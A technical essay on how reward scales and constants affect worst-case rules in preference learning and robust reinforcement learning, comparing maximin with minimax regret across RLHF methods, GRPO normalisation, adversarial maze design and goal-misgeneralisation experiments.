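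A reference also helps with uncertainty inside a single reward model. Some pessimistic methods of learning from a fixed dataset keep all the reward functions that fit the data reasonably well and apply maximin, scoring each policy by its lowest value among them. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) analyses such a method for rewards that are weighted sums of known features of the prompt and answer, and mentions that Zhu and colleagues (2023) first subtracted a fixed vector from the features. If that vector contains the reference policy's average features, the method measures every policy's value relative to the reference policy's value.

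To see why this matters, take a feature that has the same value for every answer to a prompt, such as the prompt's length. Its weight cancels out of every comparison. The only limit on the weight comes from a regularisation term λ, which keeps all the weights moderate, and the bound on the error in this weight is

K·√(D/(λN) + B²)

Here N is the number of comparisons, and K, D and B do not depend on N. Mukherjee and colleagues set λ to 1/N in their main guarantees, so the bound becomes K·√(D + B²), which does not shrink as we collect more data. Subtracting the reference's average features removes this one entirely, because every policy answers the same prompts.

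### Regret as a model of people's choices

Regret can also be used earlier, to model how people compare answers. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that people judging an unfinished chain of reasoning imagine how it will continue and what the writer could have done instead. A step may be the better one even if it has earned no reward yet. They therefore replace the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with negative regret.

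This matters for the constants because two unfinished answers may be at different points. Let s be the text so far, o the next step, π_ref the reference policy and π* the optimal policy, which balances reward against a KL penalty of weight α. Kim and colleagues show that the value of taking step o and then acting optimally has the form

Q*(s, o) = α·log(π*(o|s)/π_ref(o|s)) + β(s)

where β(s) can be any function of the text so far. When people compare two complete answers to one prompt, β is the same for both and cancels. When they compare partial answers, it may differ, and it affects the comparison.

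Measuring from the value of the situation removes it. Under a KL penalty that value is

V*(s) = α·log E[exp(Q*(s, o)/α)]

where the expectation is over steps o drawn from π_ref. Substituting the first formula into the second gives V*(s) = β(s), because the probabilities in π* add up to one. The regret V* − Q* is therefore −α·log(π*/π_ref), and β has gone. If another policy wrote the text, the regret includes a further term for how far that policy departs from the optimal one.

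V* lies between the reference policy's average value and the value of the best step. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to take a step worth 0 or a step worth 2. V* approaches the maximum, 2, as α approaches zero, and the average, 1, as α becomes very large. At α = 1 it is about 1.43. This kind of regret therefore lies between ordinary regret and the gain over a reference policy, and it can be negative for steps worth more than V*.

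Kim and colleagues report consistent gains on mathematical reasoning and on human preference data. But their method has a single reward function, so it never has to compare regrets under different hypotheses, and removing β does not make the units of two reward models comparable.

### Consistent annotators get larger rewards

Suppose one group of annotators prefers answer P to answer Q 95% of the time, and another prefers Q to P 75% of the time. If we train a reward model on each group, the gap between P and Q is ln 19, or about 2.94, for the first group and ln 3, or about 1.10, for the second, so minimax regret chooses P. But the first group may have a larger gap because it is more careful, not because it cares more. If both groups care equally, the second group's errors are about 2.7 times as large as the first's, and the rule should treat P and Q as tied. If the second group cares twice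 as much, the rule should choose Q, but it still chooses P because the learned gaps depend only on how often each group prefers each answer.

Maximin has a different bias, whose direction depends on the reference answer. Suppose both groups prefer a new answer to the reference, the first 95% of the time and the second 75%. The gains are 2.94 and 1.10, so maximin treats the less consistent group as worse off. If both groups instead prefer the reference at those same rates, the losses are 2.94 and 1.10, and maximin treats the more consistent group as worse off.

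The mislabelling in Coste and colleagues' experiment illustrates the effect. Each prompt had two answers, and the label correctly favoured the one with the higher gold score 75% of the time. A flexible enough reward model with enough data would learn a gap of ln 3 between any such pair, whether the gold scores were close or far apart. With clean labels, the best-fitting gap would be infinite, and only the limits of training would keep it finite. The size of the gap would not measure how much better one answer was in either case. All five reward models in an ensemble had the same labels, so the mislabelling probably affected them about equally. We can't assume this for reward models trained on labels from different groups of people.

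A 75% majority is ambiguous in other ways. Every annotator might choose the same answer 75% of the time, or three quarters of them might always choose one answer and the rest always the other. Or half might have a firm preference while the other half are indifferent and pick at random because they have to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies whether disagreement in the data reflects lasting differences between people, ties hidden by a forced choice, or both. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports an argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that two-way comparisons alone can be insufficient when the data do not identify the groups, and that a third response option may be needed.

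Letting people declare a tie would help separate these cases, but it would not show how much the people with firm preferences care. To measure that, the developer needs something both groups value in the same way, like the sums of money that gave certainty equivalents a common scale.

### Serving the worst-off group

The standard way to combine different groups' preferences is to add them up. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) calls the average reward across user types a natural choice. A more consistent group has larger rewards, so it influences this average more.

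Chakraborty and colleagues proposed a worst-case alternative in 2024, called MaxMin-RLHF. As Mukherjee and colleagues describe it, the method trains one reward model for each group of annotators and then looks for the policy π that maximises

minᵤ { E[rᵤ(x, y)] − β·KL(π, π_ref) }

where u ranges over the groups. In practice, each stage of training uses the reward model of whichever group currently has the lowest average reward. The KL penalty is the same for every group, so it plays no part in deciding which group that is. The constants do play a part, though only through their average for each group, and so does each group's unit. When the method identifies a group as worst off, the group may really be badly served, or its reward model may just have low constants.

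Mukherjee and colleagues criticise MaxMin-RLHF for a different reason. If a minority supplies few comparisons, its reward model will be inaccurate, and a policy trained to maximise that model's output will not please the minority. Their method, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes the groups have some traits in common. It learns K traits from everybody's data and represents each group's reward as a weighted average of them, so only the weights depend on the group.

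They tested both methods on simulated groups. In the first task, a small language model continued IMDb film reviews. The majority wanted short text, while the minority gave positive sentiment a weight of 70% and shortness 30%. In the second, a model solved school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. Both groups gave a correct answer a weight of 20%. The majority gave the remaining 80% to brevity, and the minority gave it to step-by-step, Socratic explanation. The table shows the minority's average score.

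| Minority's share of the data | MaxMin, reviews | SharedRep, reviews | MaxMin, mathematics | SharedRep, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

A maximin policy trained on the true scores reached 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. SharedRep-RLHF came closer to these scores than MaxMin-RLHF did in every review setting, and on mathematics when the minority was small. At minority shares of 15% and 20%, MaxMin-RLHF did better on mathematics and won more direct comparisons against the policy trained on the true scores (31.65% against SharedRep-RLHF's 22.76% at a share of 20%). Sharing traits seems to help when a group has little data of its own and to hurt performance when it has enough.

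These results are about estimation error. Each label recorded only which answer had the higher true score, so a gap of 0.01 produced the same label as a gap of 0.5. The learned rewards therefore could not recover the scale on which the true scores were comparable. With real people, there would be no true scores on a common scale to check the learned rewards against.

The shared traits do restrict the units somewhat. In the theory, each group's weights on the traits must be non-negative and sum to one, which rules out multiplying one group's whole reward function by ten. But as in Wilson's product example, the effect of this convention depends on the units, and here the fitting procedure determines the units of the traits.

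One theoretical result shows how consistency could affect which group counts as worst off. If only one group mattered, the optimal policy would give each answer a probability proportional to π_ref·exp(rᵤ/β). Mukherjee and colleagues state that the group with the lowest reward under the maximin policy is the one whose own optimal policy has the highest entropy, meaning that it spreads its probability most widely. If the reference policy is uniform, shrinking a group's rewards always spreads out that group's optimal policy. On this criterion, a group that answers less consistently looks worse off, even if it cares just as much.

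However, the equivalence cannot hold for arbitrary constants. Adding 100 to all of one group's rewards leaves its ideal policy, and therefore its entropy, unchanged, but can change which group has the lowest reward. The result therefore needs a convention that fixes the constants. A stated consequence also depends on this convention: the number of comparisons needed to identify the worst-off group grows with the fourth power of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in entropy between that group and any other.

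### Dividing each reward by its spread

Many developers now train language models on several rewards at once, which makes differences in scale hard to ignore. The studies below add the rewards together, so they are evidence about scale but not about worst-case rules. Most of them use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average reward. An answer's *advantage*, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

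Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained models on mathematics problems without using the correct answers. One reward, between 0 and 1, was the share of sampled answers that agreed with a given answer. The other measured the model's confidence in the words it generated, on a scale that depends on the size of its vocabulary. When they added the two rewards and then normalised the sum, confidence dominated the training signal by roughly a factor of ten and agreement had almost no influence. To correct this, they subtracted each reward's mean and divided by its standard deviation before adding.

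The full method kept about 89% of its best accuracy on GSM8K after long training, while methods that used only one of the rewards fell to 0%. But the full method also included a penalty to keep the model from becoming overconfident, and without it the normalised version broke down at around step 240 of 340. Normalising the rewards separately stopped one from dominating the other, but did not keep training stable on its own.

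Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in image generation in *Arena-T2I Hard*. They combined a Bradley–Terry model of which images people like with a checklist of whether the image matches the prompt, and normalised each separately.

| Reward used in training | Change in match to the prompt | Change in preference score |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model only | −1.1% | – |
| Checklist only | +6.8% | −2.5% |
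| Both, normalised separately | +10.5% | +3.5% |

Training on either reward alone worsened the other measure. Combining the rewards improved both measures, and the combination scored higher on the checklist's measure than the checklist alone did. The comparison covers one image model after 1,250 training steps.

A third study, *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026), normalises rewards separately for each preference group. It subtracts the average reward the group has received so far and divides by the group's standard deviation, so shifting or rescaling one group's rewards has almost no effect on training. When a model had to pick which of four films a user would watch next, it was 65.77% accurate with this method and 63.79% accurate with ordinary GRPO. The gain probably came from preventing users who are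 easy to predict from dominating the training signal. It cannot have come from correcting arbitrary units, because a correct prediction was worth the same for every group in that task.

In *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a report on an agent that carries out tasks on mobile phones, Alibaba's MAI Team objects to normalising each reward separately. Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation changes its effective weight, and so can change which attempt ranks highest. If success has a standard deviation of 0.5 within a group and speed one of 0.05, the division makes speed count ten times as much relative to success as the designers intended.

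Normalising the sum can go wrong in a similar way. The agent's reward is 1 for success, minus a small weight times the cost of the attempt. When every attempt in a group succeeds, only the cost varies, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the small weight. Trivial savings then count as much as the difference between success and failure does in other groups. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* therefore keeps the original sum and sets a minimum for the divisor. With a minimum of 0.4, a cost weight of 0.1 and costs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the advantages have a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 1.

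We think the finding and the objection are both right, because they concern different kinds of scale. The MAI Team chose the weight on cost deliberately, so dividing it away discards a judgement about what matters. Nobody chose the scale of the confidence reward, which depends on the size of a vocabulary. Bradley–Terry rewards from different groups are harder to classify, because their units reflect the consistency of preferences as well as their strength, and dividing by the spread removes information about both.

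A developer could also take the minimum of the separately normalised rewards instead of their sum. This worst-case rule would closely resemble range-normalised regret. Shifting or rescaling each reward separately would not change the rule's choice, but one terrible answer in the sample could.

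## Training experiments comparing worst-case return with worst-case regret

Researchers have also compared maximin with minimax regret when the reward function is known but the environment an agent acts in, or the population its data come from, is uncertain. Each environment is then a column of the table, each policy is an option, and the utility is the policy's *return*, the total reward it earns. Some columns have a low *ceiling*, meaning even the best policy earns little there.

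Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching the goal of a maze and 0 otherwise, and a wall blocks the goal in one of two mazes. A good navigator earns 1 in the open maze and 0 in the blocked one, while a policy that walks in circles earns 0 in both. Both policies have a minimum of 0, so maximin ranks them equally, as it did the three feeds after we added a hypothesis under which all of them were worth 0. Both also have zero regret in the blocked maze, so minimax regret depends only on the open maze and selects the navigator.

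### Adversaries that build mazes

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, let an algorithm choose the training environments. In their main experiment, a second network, the *adversary*, placed the agent, the goal and then the obstacles on a grid. The agent could see only the area near it. The researchers compared an adversary that minimised the agent's return with one that maximised its regret, and with mazes drawn at random. They then tested the agents on two difficult mazes designed by a person:

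| Training mazes | Corresponding rule | "Labyrinth" solved | "Maze" solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Averaging | 0% | 0% |
| Chosen to minimise return | Maximin | 10% | 0% |
| Chosen to maximise regret | Minimax regret | 40% | 18% |

Each percentage covers ten attempts by each of five separately trained agents, so the samples are small. All three methods did well on two easy layouts that changed only the number of obstacles, although the maximin agents were clearly worse on the one with 50 obstacles.

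The return-minimising adversary could reduce the agent's return to 0 by walling off the goal, which taught the agent nothing. A regret-maximising adversary has no reason to do this, because regret is 0 when no policy can reach the goal. If faster solutions receive more reward, regret is highest on the easiest maze that the agent still fails, so the mazes became harder as the agent improved.

The same thing happened with a simulated hopping robot, where the adversary applied forces to the joints. Over 300 rounds of training, the researchers raised the limit on these forces from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength, then removed it. The return-minimising adversary drove the reward to zero for the rest of training. The regret-maximising adversary kept the task feasible, and the robot trained against it coped better with unfamiliar masses and friction.

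### Groups with noisier data

In prediction, noise can impose the ceiling. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, studied models that must work on several populations. The usual robust method minimises the largest expected error on any population, which is maximin with the sign reversed. Their paper is theoretical and reports no training runs, but it contains a small example. Group 1 always produces the value 0.1, and group 2 produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model must make one guess for both groups, either 0.3 or 0.6, and its error is the expected squared distance from the value:

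| Guess | Error, group 1 | Error, group 2 | Largest error | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimising the largest error selects 0.6, and minimising the largest regret selects 0.3. The expected squared error is the squared distance from the group's mean plus the group's variance. Group 2's variance adds 0.25 to the error of both guesses, which is exactly a shift of one column. Without that variance, the largest error would be 0.04 for the guess of 0.3 and 0.25 for the guess of 0.6, and both rules would select 0.3. The worst-case-error rule switches to 0.6 once the variance exceeds 0.21.

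Agarwal and Zhang also give a case that favours minimising worst-case error. Models A, B and C have errors of (0, 1), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.51, 0.4) on two groups, where 0.51 stands for anything slightly above 0.5. Their largest regrets are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.51, so minimax regret selects B, although B is better than C by only 0.01 on the first group and worse by 0.5 on the second. Minimising the largest error selects C, which they call arguably the right choice. This is Chernoff's objection about tiny advantages again, and it depends on which models are available, because minimax regret also selects C if we remove A, which neither rule selects.

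Later work has developed the idea in two directions. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) concerns its computation ("excess risk" is another name for regret in prediction). Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2026), in *Leave No One Undermined*, apply regret to public policy. One of their examples is a German mentoring programme that helped adolescents of low socioeconomic status and harmed those of higher status. A planner who may not select by status has to decide what fraction to mentor:

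| Fraction mentored | Regret, low status | Regret, higher status |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.22 |
| 88% | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 82% | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Kitagawa and colleagues minimise the average of a power of regret rather than the maximum regret. The best share to mentor is 88% if they square the regrets and 82% if they cube them. As the power increases, the best share approaches the minimax regret share, which on these figures is about 75% and leaves both groups with a regret of about 0.17.

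A planner using maximin would compare the adolescents' prospects themselves. If those of low status had worse prospects whatever the planner did, the planner would mentor everyone. We think this policy is defensible. Although a blocked maze's low maximum return is a reason to ignore the maze, a group's poor prospects can be a reason to give its members priority.

### Rare levels and the wrong goal

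Several later methods, including robust prioritised level replay (PLR⊥) and ACCEL, dropped the trained adversary. They draw random *levels* (individual settings of the environment), keep those with the highest estimated regret in a buffer, and train the agent on them. ACCEL also makes random edits to the levels in the buffer.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, used both methods to study *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In one of their three environments, a mouse earns 1 for reaching cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner does well until the cheese is somewhere else. The researchers varied the share of training levels in which the two goals called for different behaviour, from none to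 all, and tested the agents on levels that were mostly of this kind.

The main comparison is between regret-based methods and *domain randomisation*, a baseline that trains on randomly drawn levels and maximises average return. In two environments, domain randomisation learned the wrong goal until about 10% of training levels distinguished the right goal from the wrong one. In the third, it needed about 1%. Every regret-based method generalised correctly at 1% in the cheese-in-the-corner environment, and ACCEL with exact regrets did so in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. In the environment where domain randomisation did best, it was still less robust at low shares of such levels after 1,500 million training steps than most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

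Separate shifts cannot explain these results, because averaging ignores them too. The results depend on how rare the levels that separate the goals are. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and these levels make up a share α of training, a policy that fails on all of them loses at most α on average. Training that stops within ε of the best average can therefore produce such a policy whenever α is at most ε. A policy within ε of the minimax regret optimum loses at most ε on any mixture of levels, however rare they were in training. This guarantee assumes that the agent can observe which level it is in and that the reward for the true goal is reliable everywhere.

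Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested maximin only in an appendix, in two of the three environments. They changed PLR⊥ and two versions of ACCEL to keep the levels with the lowest return. The resulting agents performed poorly even on ordinary levels. In the cheese-in-the-corner environment, about 80% of the levels in the buffer were unsolvable under most settings, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels drawn at random.

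The researchers suspect that the agents failed mainly because they never received any reward to learn from. If so, the experiment is better evidence about learning under maximin than about the policies that maximin ranks highest. But even with perfect optimisation, maximin would rank every policy equally once the set contains an unsolvable level, because every policy, including one that always goes to the corner, would have a worst-case return of 0.

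### Estimating the best attainable result

To calculate regret, we need to know the highest achievable return, which is unknown in most environments. Dennis and colleagues estimated regret by training a second agent alongside the first and subtracting the first agent's average return from the second's best. If neither agent can solve a maze, this estimate is 0 even if the maze is solvable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimated the highest achievable return as the highest that any attempt had achieved on a level, and compared this with exact values from a search algorithm.

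Let m̂ᵢ be the estimated ceiling of level i, and eᵢ the amount by which it falls short of the true one. Then

estimated regret = m̂ᵢ − uᵢ(x) = Rᵢ(x) − eᵢ

Adding a constant to every return on the level still has no effect, because it changes m̂ᵢ and uᵢ(x) by the same amount. But the error eᵢ does not cancel, and if it differs between levels, it shifts their regrets by different amounts. Suppose the ceiling is 1 on two levels and the agent earns 0.8 on the first and 0.1 on the second. Its regrets are 0.2 and 0.9. If no attempt on the second level has earned more than 0.1, the estimated regrets are 0.2 and 0, and training concentrates on the first level, although the second has the larger regret. If we use the same estimate for every ceiling, minimax regret becomes maximin.

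Such errors probably explain the worst result for regret in the 2025 experiments, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it used estimated regrets, although it did well with exact regrets. This happened in the third environment, where the mouse uses keys to open chests and the goals favour different behaviour on levels with many keys and few chests. An agent rarely earns a high return there by chance, so the estimated maximum returns were too low.

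In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) examined two common estimates of regret on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot navigation task, with the agent's success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One estimate subtracts the agent's predicted return from the highest return seen on the level. It rose slightly with the agent's success rate, although regret should fall. The other, *positive value loss*, measures how far results exceed the agent's predictions, and it was so noisy that levels the agent had mastered often scored highly. Regret worked well where the researchers could compute it exactly.

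Rutherford and colleagues propose scoring levels by p(1 − p) instead, where p is the agent's success rate. Training on high-scoring levels outperformed domain randomisation, prioritised level replay and ACCEL in four environments. Unsolvable levels score 0, so there is no need to estimate the highest achievable return. Separate affine rescalings of the rewards don't change the score either, because it depends only on the success rate. However, the method loses the worst-case guarantee, because a solvable level that the agent never solves also scores 0, even though it has the largest possible regret in success rate.

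The tests used a sample of 10,000 solvable levels and measured success on the worst few per cent. If the best policy always succeeds on a solvable level, the highest achievable return is the same on all of them, so worst-case return and worst-case regret rank policies the same way. Removing unsolvable levels therefore fixes maximin, provided someone can identify those levels.

The older estimates remain in use. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still weights its training environments by positive value loss.

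Estimating the best result is easier in prediction, because regret subtracts the best model's error from the chosen model's error, and much of the noise cancels when both are measured on the same sample. Agarwal and Zhang show that for squared error and a set of models closed under averaging, the sampling error in minimax regret can shrink as 1/n, where n is the number of data points. They also give a case where the sampling error in minimizing the largest error shrinks no faster than about 1/√n.

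### One reward unit throughout

A piece of cheese is worth 1 in every maze, so the maze experiments vary the highest achievable return but not the units. An unsolvable maze lowers that maximum but also removes all the differences between policies, so even this is not a pure shift. The noise in Agarwal and Zhang's example is closer to a pure shift.

A theorem from the 2020 paper relies on measuring rewards in a common unit. It assumes that every outcome is either a success or a failure, and that the gap between the worst success and the best failure exceeds the spread of rewards within either class. Under these conditions, if some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimax regret chooses a policy that does so. This is because such a policy's regret is always smaller than the gap, while a policy that fails a solvable maze has regret at least as large as the gap.

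Now suppose a slow policy earns 0.8 in one maze and 1 in another, while a fast policy earns 1 in the first but fails the second and earns 0. Their largest regrets are 0.2 and 1, so minimax regret chooses the slow policy. If we divide all rewards in the second maze by ten, the largest regrets become 0.2 and 0.1, and minimax regret chooses the fast policy, even though it fails a maze that the slow one can solve. An experimenter could test this by rescaling the rewards in some training mazes.

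Agarwal and Zhang vary the scale in one version of their method, which divides each group's regret by a measure of how far the group may differ from the training data. This gives tighter guarantees for groups close to that data when a single model is best for every group. That model has zero regret for every group, so it minimizes worst-case regret whatever the divisors are. When no single model is best for every group, the divisors can change which model minimizes worst-case regret.

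In *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Li (2024) also treat the reward function as uncertain, and their agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. It considers every reward function under which no policy beats the expert by more than some tolerance, and minimises its largest regret over that set. They measure regret against a second policy, used in place of the best one. They report better results than conventional imitation learning on complex tasks and in new environments.

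In this method, the tolerance sets the units in which regret is measured. If the best policy beats the expert by five times the tolerance under some reward function, the set excludes that function but includes a copy of it divided by five. If the class of reward functions contains every rescaled copy of each function, the largest copy in the set is the one under which the expert falls short of the best policy by exactly the tolerance. A policy's regret under each reward function is then, in effect, measured as a multiple of the expert's regret, so a reward function counts for more the closer the expert came to optimising it.
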